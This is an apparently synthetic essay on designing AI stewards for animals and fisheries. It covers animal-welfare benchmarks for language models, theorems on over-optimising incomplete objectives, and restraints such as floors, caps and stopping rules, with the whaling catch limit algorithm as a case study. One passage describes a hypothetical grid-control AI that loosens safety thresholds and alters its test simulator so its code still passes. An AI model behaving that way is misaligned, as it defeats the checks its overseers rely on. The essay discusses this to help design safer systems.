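A high score on a test like ANIMA might show that a model knows what animals need, that it expresses concern for them, or that animals would be better off if it made decisions. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model might express great concern for foxes but recommend moving them in spring, when the cubs still depend on their mothers.

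ANIMA mostly tests how much concern for animals an answer expresses. It has dimensions for evidence and practical advice, but the grader judges how an answer reads. In one sample, about whether mussels and other bivalves have feelings, the grader wrote that figures in the answer "lend authority" but gave no sign of having checked them. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024) had proposed scoring truthfulness separately from consideration for animals, which is a better design. A stricter test of knowledge would have models predict the results of welfare experiments absent from their training data, such as which compartment a mink will work hardest to enter.

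Anima International points out that training can make a model repeat a belief about animals without making it act on it. In a project with current models, the organization found that most call animal welfare important when asked, but they vary much more in whether they defend it when it conflicts with something else.

Two newer benchmarks test choices instead of opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. The option that best matched each request involved animal exploitation, such as a bullfight for someone who wanted authentic Seville culture. The best model avoided exploitation 64.7% of the time and the worst 19%, compared with 65% for choosing at random.

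Scores below chance don't prove that the models are indifferent to animals, because a good travel agent also tries to book what the customer asked for. Nobody has yet measured what human agents would book. The differences between outings are more informative. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more when more of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. This suggests that the models learned which activities are controversial, rather than a general view about captivity.

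Changing the system prompt to describe a travel company that cares about people, animals and places raised the rate of harmless bookings by 48 points on average.

The other benchmark specifies how much fuel it takes to spare an animal. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 of about 200 units. The tractors had more fuel than they needed, and the model that harvested the most corn from its own field killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters.

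The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. How they treated animals depended mainly on their instructions. When the briefing listed moral conduct among the scored goals, without defining it, five of the six models that reason before answering killed animals in fewer than 6% of encounters. Without that goal, all six killed animals in at least 84% of encounters.

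The effect was fragile. Adding four lines of tractor-driving instructions that did not mention animals raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Brazilek and colleagues think the driving rules led the models to act as machine operators rather than moral agents. Any AI steward in real use will also have operating instructions, usually far longer than four lines.

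The researchers also told two Claude models explicitly that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, and their kill rates fell from 19% and 7.5% to below 1%. A designer should therefore include the animals in the objective rather than rely on the model's general morality to take them into account. This works for deaths, which a program can count, but pain and boredom have to be measured through indicators that are hard to validate.

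A model's result on one test predicts little about its result on another. Of the four models given both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the travel-agent test and worst in the tractor test. All nine models in the tractor test also killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. In conversation, models had been more protective of animals that people don't farm, but those conversations were about cats, dogs and dolphins, while the tractor game had opossums and boars. One explanation is that the models were protecting the farmer's property. A steward that protected animals for that reason would do little for wild ones such as herring.

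Researchers have tested many times whether language models express concern for animals and a few times what they choose in simulations, but have barely tested whether they know what animals need. None of these studies measured whether living animals fared better. A farm company could measure this for hens by randomly assigning similar barns to a steward with or without the extra training. Vets who didn't know which barn had which steward could then record lameness, injuries and deaths. A herring trial could use boats instead of barns, with an observer on each boat to time how long the fish take to die.

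## Limiting how hard the system pursues an incomplete objective

No list of welfare indicators or minimum populations covers everything that matters for a hen, a herring stock or a sea. The designer of an AI steward should therefore expect its objective to be incomplete, and can reduce the damage from what it omits by limiting how hard the system pursues it.

Suppose an agency has 12 units of something scarce, such as sea area, to divide among fish yield, habitat and the diversity of species. The true value of a division is

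√yield + √habitat + √diversity,

so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The agency can measure only yield, and rewards its AI system for yield alone. The system takes the units it needs equally from the other two goods.

| Yield | Habitat | Diversity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

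The reward rises in every row. True value also rises at first, because yield was the scarcest good, but it peaks when all three goods are equal. Once yield passes about 6.3, the sea is in a worse state than before the system started, and by the last row true value is 42% below its peak. An agency that tried the system briefly would see only the initial improvement.

### What happens to goods that the objective leaves out

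*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses a general version of this problem. In its model, the world contains L goods, in amounts s₁ to s_L, and the true value U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function C also rises with each good. Each good i has a lowest possible level bᵢ. The reward rises with each of J goods, where J < L, and does not depend on the others.

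They first prove that if the system settles into a final state, every unnamed good k is at its lowest level, s_k = b_k. If any habitat were left, the system could convert some of it into yield and score higher, so that state would not be final.

Their main theorem identifies when this becomes disastrous. Its condition is that for every value u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up with a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If this holds, then for any u, however low, and any incomplete reward, each unnamed good has some threshold B. If the good can fall below B, pursuing the reward eventually drives true value down to u or lower. The converse is also true: if the guarantee holds, so does the condition.

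*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the effect of the threshold with an example. True value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The system is rewarded only for happiness. If it starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6, and beauty cannot fall below zero, it ends at about (4.25, 0), where true value is about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would drop to about −5.68.

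Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two they reward, the total across all four eventually falls below its starting level.

### Neth's objections to the theorem

Neth points out that the theorem does not prove that pursuing an incomplete reward does harm in any actual case. The harm depends on how low the goods left out of the reward can fall. In the example with happiness and beauty, a system that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, improves because it also ends at 4.25. This is only partly reassuring for a steward of animals, because a species can fall as low as extinction.

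He also objects that the condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the three-goods example, where value can't fall below zero, even though rewarding yield alone still does serious damage there.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance: some unnamed good starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If the system then drives all unnamed goods to their minimum, the result must be worse than the starting state. The three-goods example meets this condition. The best division without any habitat is (6, 0, 6), worth 4.90, less than the 5.89 at the start.

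In this version, the starting point matters. Suppose the steward takes over a badly run sea at (1, 1, 1), worth 3, where nine of the 12 units go to waste. Rewarding yield alone would take it to (12, 0, 0), worth 3.46, so even this crude objective would do some good. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when the sea is already in reasonable condition. Neth adds that all these results concern the long run. They don't show how quickly the damage arrives, which an agency would need to know to schedule its reviews.

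### Two remedies, and who has to reply

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy limits side effects by making the system keep every good that its objective leaves out at its present level, so any gain in the reward is a real gain. If the agency starts at (2, 4, 4), with two units unused, the system can raise yield to 4 and reach the best possible division. But at (2, 5, 5) all 12 units are in use, so the system can do nothing, although moving two of them to yield would help. The remedy therefore lets a steward use spare resources but not trade one good for another. It also requires the system to protect goods that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is hard to build.

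Their second remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and either keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. To choose what to reward, the person compares how much true value each good would add for the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the good's sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the three-goods example, every unit uses the same amount of resources, so a good's sensitivity is 1/(2√sᵢ). At (2, 5, 5), it is 0.35 for yield and 0.22 for the other two, so the person rewards yield. At (4, 4, 4), all three sensitivities are equal and the person stops the system. If the system overshoots to (6, 3, 3), yield has the lowest sensitivity, and the person should reward habitat or diversity instead.

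This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world little between reviews. If it might destroy much habitat for a tiny gain in yield, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. The person rewards trades between the most and least sensitive goods while the system holds the rest fixed, and repeating this leads to the best possible state.

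Updating the objective requires somebody who can respond to what the system does. If nobody ever sends a new objective or an off signal, the system has a fixed objective again and the original theorem applies. Website users can complain when the posts get worse, but seabirds cannot report that habitat has become scarcer than fish, so a guardian would have to notice this for them by surveying goods that the objective leaves out.

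Neth finds this circular, because anyone who could measure every good and its sensitivity would know the true value and would not need a proxy. The objection is too strong for a fishery, where an agency might be able to afford a habitat survey every five years. Such surveys would be too infrequent to train a system on, but frequent enough to correct one. But the objection holds for goods that nobody can measure, such as what people in 2126 will want from the sea.

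Experience with language models also suggests that updating has limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

### Naming every good is not enough

Adding habitat and diversity to the reward helps only if the reward also gets the trade-offs roughly right. If the reward is 2 × yield + habitat + diversity, a unit of yield always adds two units of reward and a unit of anything else adds only one, so the system still goes to (12, 0, 0). If the designer keeps the square roots but counts yield double, as 2√yield + √habitat + √diversity, the system stops at (8, 2, 2), which is worth 5.66. That is slightly worse than the starting point but far better than the 3.46 at (12, 0, 0).

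Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues proved a general version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). Their result covers rewards that rise with everything people care about but may trade the goods off at the wrong rates. Such a reward can always lead to the worst of the states in which increasing any good requires reducing another. In the three-goods example, this is any division that gives all 12 units to one good.

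They also proved that a reward can match true value almost everywhere and still give its highest score to the worst possible state, however small the allowed error. The proof constructs such a reward by adding a very narrow spike to the true value at that state. Random checks would almost never find the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser would.

These results show only that bad rewards exist within the permitted error. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how often training would produce one, and they describe the reward with the spike as unnatural. The trade-off problem is more worrying for a steward, because the easiest way to write an objective is as a weighted sum of goods.

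*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable system will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In one example, a system runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

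Their proof gives a minimum for how much information a safe objective must contain. The minimum grows as each outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designer must specify safe alternatives for more circumstances. But the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. In practice, a designer who knows that a collapsed herring stock is bad can infer the same about cod. The proof is therefore weak evidence about a steward that only sets catch limits, and more relevant to a system that can act in many different ways.

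Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the system for departing from a default way of acting that uses no information about its surroundings. Under mild conditions, if the penalty is the right size, the system can do better than the default even when its objective contains very little information. The proof does not include a method for finding that size.

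### What caution costs in simulated fisheries

Simulated fisheries give some idea of how much a designer loses by restraining a system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained to set quotas in a simple fishery. Mathematicians already knew the best policy, which is to stop fishing when the stock is below a certain size and catch all the excess above it. Without access to the equations, the system did about as well as this policy over 100 simulations, while leaving slightly more fish in the sea.

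Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the trained system stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, a period of steep decline. For every year, it recommended a smaller catch than the real one, and it eventually recommended closing the fishery. Nobody can tell whether the hake would have recovered if these recommendations had been followed. They also warn that a badly chosen reward could lead such a system to do unexpected damage.

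*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) tested several objectives in a harder setting. It simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially licensed lakes in Alberta, Canada. Walleye breed erratically, and in the model each year has a 2.5% chance of producing a generation 10 to 30 times the usual size. The simulated managers saw only survey estimates, with typical errors of 10%.

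The researchers used three objectives. The first was the total weight of the catch. The second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady catches over occasional large ones. The third counted only trophy fish, those more than ten years old.

For each objective, they compared five kinds of policy. The simplest sets the same fishing rate every year. A standard Canadian precautionary rule stops fishing when biomass falls below 40% of a reference level and allows the full rate at 80%. A tuned version keeps the rule's shape but uses numbers chosen by a computer. The last two are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One receives only biomass as input, and the other also receives the average weight of the fish. The next table gives each policy's average score over 500 runs of 1,000 simulated years. Scores are comparable only within a column.

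| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, biomass only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Very different policies produced similar total catches. The constant policy took about 13% of the fish every year, while the tuned rule took none when fish were scarce and up to 63% when they were plentiful. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat most of the scores as equal because they vary by about 25 points from run to run. But with 500 runs, each average is accurate to about one point, so the gap between 229 and 253 is real. The standard precautionary rule caught about 10% less than the best-scoring policy and 4% less than the constant policy.

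Caution therefore lowered the score on this objective only slightly. When many policies catch nearly the same weight of fish, an agency can choose among them by another criterion, such as how many fish they leave for predators. None of the three objectives gives any credit for fish left in the lake, so nothing in them would lead the simulated systems to make that choice.

For trophy fishing, however, the network given average weight scored 127, about 30% more than the best alternative, by fishing in bursts. After a large generation of young fish appeared, it waited until they were old enough to count toward the score, then caught a large share of them in a short time, fishing at a rate of about 75% in one burst. An agency that required a constant rate would have lost a quarter of the trophy score.

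The gain depended on the extra information. Biomass alone doesn't show whether there are many small fish or a few large ones, and the network given only biomass did slightly worse than the constant rate. But the extra information made no difference to the total catch, which surprised the researchers, and it slightly lowered the score for steady catches. When the objective was steady catches, the fishing rate set by the network with the extra information also fluctuated erratically. The researchers think this happened because the network relied heavily on average weight, which the surveys measured with errors.

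The objective determines which measurements appear worth paying for. An agency that judged surveys only by whether they raised the system's score would stop weighing walleye under one objective, continue under another, and stop counting seabirds under all three. Surveys of goods the objective leaves out need separate funding, because they never raise the system's score.

The trophy policy is also a small example of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The objective did not include a steady catch, and the system gave it up, leaving long periods with little or no fishing.

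Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about restraint. It predicts that making a system optimise less strongly will reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile, because this weakens all of its planning. The results for total catch suggest that the loss of performance depends on the task and on the kind of restraint. They do not refute the prediction, because catch curves are flatter near their peak than the curves for many other tasks.

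One kind of restraint can give up twice as much catch as another in the same fishery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a fishery with the same growth rate as the imaginary herring, and includes a cautious policy that always takes half the maximum sustainable yield. Applied to the 1,000-tonne herring stock, this policy would catch 50 tonnes a year and leave about 854 tonnes in the sea. Halving the fishing rate instead, from 0.2 to 0.1, would catch 75 tonnes a year and leave 750. The fixed catch protects more fish, but gives up 50% of the maximum sustainable yield rather than 25%.

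### Floors

Floors can restrain a system whether it maximises a single good or an index. In the three-goods example, the agency could require the system to keep minimum amounts of habitat and diversity while it maximises yield.

| Floor for habitat and diversity | Final division | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0, 0) | 3.46 |
| 2 | (8, 2, 2) | 5.66 |
| 3 | (6, 3, 3) | 5.91 |
| 4 | (4, 4, 4) | 6.00 |
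| 5 | (2, 5, 5) | 5.89 |

Any floor between about 2.9 and 5 leaves the sea at least as well off as it was at the start, so the agency doesn't need to find the perfect one. But the system uses up everything above the floor, so habitat and diversity end at the floor. If surveys overstate both by a third, a floor of 3 actually leaves 2.25 of each, and true value ends at 5.74, below its starting level. The agency should therefore set floors higher than the lowest level it would accept.

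Developers can already apply floors to language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness above a floor. As the model writes each word, the method gives harmlessness enough weight to meet the floor. The researchers scored harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Pushing the score much higher would bring little benefit, so −12 is a reasonable floor.

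A steward would need a stricter version, because this floor applies to the expected score. Habitat that scores 6 half the time and 0 the other half averages 3, but the animals living there would not survive the periods at 0. The researchers also used GPT-4 to identify acceptable answers, and suggest using human feedback as well. An agency choosing a floor for a fish stock has to rely on evidence such as the population below which breeding fails.

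Designers also need to specify what the system should do when a good has fallen below its floor. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained another system to pay for conservation in an ecosystem that could suddenly collapse. It usually restored the ecosystem after a collapse, but in 3 of 100 simulations it left the ecosystem collapsed because restoring it would have cost more than it was worth under the reward. A floor with an instruction to rebuild would forbid this, though the agency would then have to pay for the restoration.

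### Caps

A cap limits how much of the rewarded good the system pursues. If the agency caps yield at four units, the system has no reason to take more. One way to find a cap is to let a system over-optimise in testing. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method in which researchers train language models without restraint and plot their reward against a more reliable score. They do this several times, note the reward at which the more reliable score stops improving in each run, and choose the most conservative of these values. They then train the real model only until its reward reaches that value.

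This needs a more reliable score, at least during testing. An agency could get one from a few intensively studied lakes and apply the cap to the rest, if the lakes are similar enough.

A cap does not constrain how the system treats the remaining goods. With yield capped at 4, the division (4, 8, 0) scores as well as (4, 4, 4) but is worth only 4.83. The agency therefore needs to tell the system to leave alone anything it does not need to reach the cap. With that instruction, a cap can protect even goods that nobody thought to list.

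Suppose the agency has overlooked a fourth good, an undamaged seabed, and the sea's 16 units start out divided equally among the four goods, for a true value of 8. With floors of 3 on habitat and diversity but no cap, the system takes all four units from the seabed and one each from habitat and diversity. Yield rises to 10, and true value falls to 6.63. With a cap of 6 on yield but no floors, the system needs only two more units to reach the cap. Even if it takes both from the seabed, true value falls only to 7.86.

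### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends or pauses the system's work when something outside the reward gets worse. Neth recommends a version he calls "chill optimization", in which people let a system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but not how much each good contributes to it.

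Delay in noticing a decline weakens this rule. Suppose the system in the three-goods example moves one unit a year into yield. True value peaks in year 2. If nobody recognises the decline until year 6, the system will have reached (8, 2, 2), which is worse than where it started. Neth also notes that the cause of a decline can be hard to find. A warming sea could reduce diversity while the steward is doing good work, and stopping the steward might then make matters worse. For animals and ecosystems, the warning of a decline also has to come from surveys.

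*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule for when to stop training that does not depend on a warning sign. It treats the true and proxy rewards as directions and measures the angle between them. If designers know that the angle is below some limit, they can calculate when further training might start to reduce the true reward, and stop before then. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. In many of the others, stopping early would have lost some of the benefit. The method also requires a known limit on the angle, and nobody knows how to calculate one for an objective such as the good of a herring stock.

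The same experiments found smaller declines when systems planned only a short way ahead. Google DeepMind's report also favours short planning horizons, with human approval as one way to judge each step. If an AI steward worked this way, whoever approved its steps would be responsible for considering the distant future. If that person considered only the next few seasons, the short horizon would have the same effect as a very high discount rate.

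### Choosing at random among good options

Designers can restrict how a system chooses its actions rather than what it achieves. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random choice will probably be safe, but a system that searches for an extreme apple might find the rotten one.

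Suppose an agency has 1,000 possible catch plans, and a quantilizer picks at random from the 100 with the highest scores. If the top-scoring plan is disastrous, an ordinary optimiser will always choose it, while the quantilizer will choose it 1% of the time. This risk accumulates with repeated choices, so a quantilizer that makes a fresh choice every year for 50 years has a 39% chance of choosing the disastrous plan at least once.

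The agency also has to decide which plans to trust. Past quotas are an obvious source, but they include the northern cod quotas of the 1980s, which allowed overfishing.

### Combining the limits

Floors, caps and stopping rules fail in different circumstances, so a designer can use them together. Floors work best for goods that the agency can name and survey. A cap gives some protection to goods the agency has overlooked, and a stopping rule can halt the system when it causes damage that the floors and cap didn't prevent.

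For the herring system, the agency could set a floor for spawning biomass well above the level at which breeding fails, and cap the fishing rate at 0.16. In the growth model, this cap would reduce the yearly catch from a possible 100 tonnes to 96. The agency could also pause fishing if seabirds near the herring grounds failed to breed for two years in a row, even if the herring appeared healthy. A pause might be unnecessary if the seabirds failed to breed for a reason unrelated to the herring, so the agency should decide in advance who will investigate and how long the boats will wait.

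## Testing the decision rule in simulation before using it

Before using the limits on the herring system, an agency can simulate the fishery to see how they work together when surveys are wrong or the herring breed badly for ten years. It can't learn this just by reading the limits, though each looks sensible alone. Fisheries scientists write such limits as a harvest control rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns survey results into a permitted catch. They call testing the rule in simulation "management strategy evaluation". Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) describes adopting an untested rule as a gamble when a fishery has several competing objectives, as most do.

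*Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* (Cooke, 1999) explains why scientists should test the rule for setting catch limits rather than a single year's limit. The risk of any one limit depends on how managers will set later ones. Taking 100 tonnes of herring this year is fairly safe if a bad survey will lead to a cut next year, but much riskier if ministers will allow 100 tonnes again whatever the survey shows.

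### From objectives to a rule

The agency first needs objectives it can score in a simulation, such as a 95% chance that the herring stay above 200 tonnes for 30 years. Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, complain that managers mostly offer statements such as "ensure the long term conservation of the stocks", which no analysis can test.

Scientists then build many simulated stocks, called operating models, which may differ in how quickly the herring grow and how accurate the surveys are. Together, the models should cover every plausible account of the real stock. The agency also decides in advance what data it will collect, how it will analyse them, and what formula will set the catch.

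A computer runs the operating model and the strategy together. In each simulated year, the model produces a survey result that includes errors, and the strategy sets a catch from that result, not from the true size of the stock. The boats take the catch, the stock changes, and the next year begins. Each run covers decades of simulated time, and scientists usually do hundreds of runs.

Suppose the agency runs a very small simulation, without random variation, to compare three rules for the herring. Two use constant fishing rates, one of 0.2 and the other of 0.1. The third uses 0.2 when the survey estimate is at least 500 tonnes, and lowers the rate in proportion when the estimate is below that. The carrying capacity is 1,000 tonnes throughout. Each cell gives the long-run biomass and then the yearly catch, in tonnes.

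| Simulated world | Rate of 0.2 | Rate of 0.1 | Sliding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency is right about everything | 500 / 100 | 750 / 75 | 500 / 100 |
| Surveys read 50% too high | 250 / 75 | 625 / 94 | 308 / 85 |
| Herring grow half as fast | 0 / 0 | 500 / 50 | 333 / 44 |
| Both errors | 0 / 0 | 250 / 38 | 182 / 30 |

The constant rate of 0.2 wipes out the herring in two of the four worlds. The sliding rate yields just as large a catch when the agency is right, and keeps some herring in every world. But a rate of 0.1 leaves more herring than the sliding rate in every world and yields a larger catch in three of them. The choice between the sliding rate and 0.1 depends on how likely the first world is and on how much the agency values herring that nobody catches, and a simulation can't settle the second question.

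Finally, the agency adopts the rule exactly as it was tested. If ministers accept the formula but raise the catch it sets whenever boats are idle, they are using a different rule, which nobody has tested. The Canadian government did something similar in 1989, when it allowed almost twice the cod catch that its usual rule implied.

### Why the whaling rule of 1975 failed

The International Whaling Commission adopted this method after an untested rule had failed. After abandoning the Blue Whale Unit, it introduced a procedure in 1975 that managed each stock separately and relied on maximum sustainable yield (MSY). *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) describes the procedure's three categories of stock. A stock more than 10% below the size that produces MSY was a "protection stock", and nobody could hunt it commercially. For stocks between that threshold and the MSY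 size, the permitted catch rose with stock size from zero to 90% of MSY. For larger stocks, the limit was generally also 90% of MSY.

The rule looks cautious because it includes a safety margin and a closure, but it relied on MSY, the stock size that produces it, and the stock's size before whaling began, none of which scientists could estimate reliably. Suppose a stock has a carrying capacity of 10,000 whales and now numbers 5,300. If MSY occurs at 50% of carrying capacity, the stock is 6% above the MSY size and whalers can take the full 90% of MSY. If it occurs at 60%, the stock is almost 12% below the MSY size and the catch is zero. Gambell puts the MSY size at around 50–60% of the original abundance, so either catch limit was defensible.

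Scientists updated their estimates every year, which often made catch limits swing widely, especially for stocks near the MSY size. By the early 1980s the Commission's Scientific Committee could agree on advice for almost no stocks except those already under protection. Gambell considers this disagreement an important factor in the Commission's 1982 decision to halt commercial whaling from the 1986 season. The 1975 procedure had no rule for handling uncertain estimates, and a simulation with realistic survey errors would probably have exposed the problem before it was used.

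### How the catch limit algorithm works

Scientists working alone or in pairs then developed five competing procedures. In 1991 the Scientific Committee recommended Justin Cooke's procedure, with a minority dissenting, and the Commission accepted its final specification in 1994. The procedure's central formula is called the catch limit algorithm.

The algorithm needs only two kinds of data: the number of whales killed in each past year, and estimates of abundance from sighting surveys, with their margins of error. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out the calculation. The algorithm contains a simple population model with three unknowns: the stock's productivity μ, which can be anything from 0 to 5% a year; its present size D as a fraction of carrying capacity; and the bias of the surveys. If these were known exactly, the catch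 limit for a stock of P whales would be

3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P if D is above 0.54, and otherwise zero.

In the same model, the stock grows each year by 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − D²). The next table applies both formulas to a stock with a carrying capacity of 10,000 whales and a productivity of 2%.

| Whales | Yearly growth | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 276 |
| 8,000 | 82 | 125 |
| 7,500 | 93 | 95 |
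| 6,000 | 109 | 22 |
| 5,400 or fewer | 109 at 5,400 | 0 |

Whalers would therefore reduce an unhunted stock until growth and catch were equal, at about 75% of carrying capacity. Productivity appears in both formulas and cancels out, so this level is the same for slow-breeding and fast-breeding whales. Unlike the 1975 procedure, this one doesn't require knowing the stock level at which MSY occurs.

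Since nobody knows the three quantities exactly, the algorithm considers every combination within its ranges and gives more weight to those that fit the surveys. This produces a range of possible catch limits, each with a probability. The version the Commission chose takes the value at the 40th percentile, slightly below the middle. If the possible limits follow a normal distribution centred on 100 whales, the algorithm allows a catch of about 95 when the standard deviation is 20 and about 90 when it is 40. Poorer information leads to a smaller catch, which gives whalers a reason to support better surveys.

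The algorithm is also designed to give surveys less weight than their precision justifies. It multiplies their variances by 16, so a survey with a standard error of 20% is treated as if the error were 80%. One unusual count therefore moves the catch limit only a little, a protection the Canadian assessors lacked when they accepted the misleading cod survey of 1986. The drawback is that the limit also responds more slowly when a survey shows a real decline.

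In the version Gambell describes, the catch limit also falls if more than ten years pass without a survey. It drops every year by 20% of the average catch over the previous ten years, so a fleet that had been taking its full limit would have a limit of zero within about five years.

### The errors it had to survive

Scientists tested the candidate rules on simulated whale populations with different starting sizes and breeding rates, then added faults. Aldrin and colleagues later reran many of these trials, including the following.

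| Fault | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Biased surveys | Every survey read 50% too high, or 50% too low |
| Missing catches | Past records showed only half of the whales killed |
| Sudden deaths | The population halved at random, once every 50 years on average |
| A changing sea | Carrying capacity doubled, or halved, over 100 years |
| Infrequent surveys | Surveys took place every ten years instead of every five |
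| Severe depletion | The stock started at 5% of carrying capacity |

The original tests also included productivity that jumped up or down every 33 years, and a scenario in which surveys stopped when management began.

Missing catches matter because the algorithm uses past catches to estimate the stock's original size. Suppose 6,000 whales are alive today and records show 4,000 kills. Ignoring births and natural deaths, the original stock was 10,000, so 60% remains and whaling can continue. If whalers actually killed 8,000, the original stock was 14,000, only 43% remains, and the catch should be zero. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme*, which accepted the procedure in 1994, records that the Soviet Union had in fact significantly under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales.

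Uncertainty about stock boundaries required a separate solution, because a single catch limit for two mixed stocks can wipe out the weaker one, as in the earlier example of two herring groups. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2003) describes how the Commission's procedure sets catch limits for small areas, with scientists defining more areas when they know less about the boundaries. Whalers then cannot take the whole catch from one place.

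The five candidates were hard to compare because any of them could look safer by allowing fewer catches. The Scientific Committee therefore asked the developers to tune each procedure to three levels, at which the median population of mature females after 100 years in one reference trial was 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity. The committee then compared the candidates at each level, using 18 statistics from 12 trials. Six of the eight statistics about risk concerned the population's lowest point, and the other two concerned its final size.

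The Commission chose the 72% tuning. Gambell, who worked for the Commission, described 72% as an objective, but the Scientific Committee later said this was a common misreading. *The RMP's Catch Limit Algorithm* (David 2006), a blog post about whaling, quotes the Committee's explanation. The reference trial was deliberately pessimistic, with an MSY of only 1% of the stock a year. In trials with an MSY of 4%, the population ended considerably higher. The tuning level is a setting, and the actual population depends on which simulated world is closest to the truth.

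The blog also quotes the fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth, who thought the procedure so cautious that "it will waste much of a potential harvest". Kirkwood and Smith call the 54% threshold essentially arbitrary and highly conservative. They think it may suit whales, since much of the public would prefer no commercial whaling, but that it would be much less suitable for many fish stocks.

### Accepted but not used

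The Commission has not used the procedure for commercial whaling. Its 1994 resolution required other rules first, including an inspection scheme that could detect false catch reports. The members, who had agreed on a formula but not on whether anyone should hunt whales, never completed the package. The halt to commercial whaling was still in force when they met in September 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

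Norway, which objected to the halt and is not bound by it, uses the algorithm for its own minke whale hunt in the north-eastern Atlantic. At the time of Aldrin and colleagues' study, it used the 60% tuning instead of the Commission's 72%. Japan, which left the Commission in 2019, also calculates its limits in line with the procedure, as documents from its Fisheries Agency show. It too started with the 60% tuning.

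Aldrin and colleagues worked on retuning the algorithm with some funding from Norway's fisheries ministry. They found that a 100-year test is too short for whales, because the simulated populations were still recovering when it ended, so they extended it to 300 years. They also redefined the pessimistic 1% as a share of all whales except calves, instead of mature whales only. The old 1% is about 0.6% on the new scale, so whales in the new test breed faster.

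| Original tuning | Percentile used | Old test, 300 years | New test, 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 40th | 76% | 78% |
| 66% | 46th | 74% | 76% |
| 60% | 52nd | 73% | 72% |

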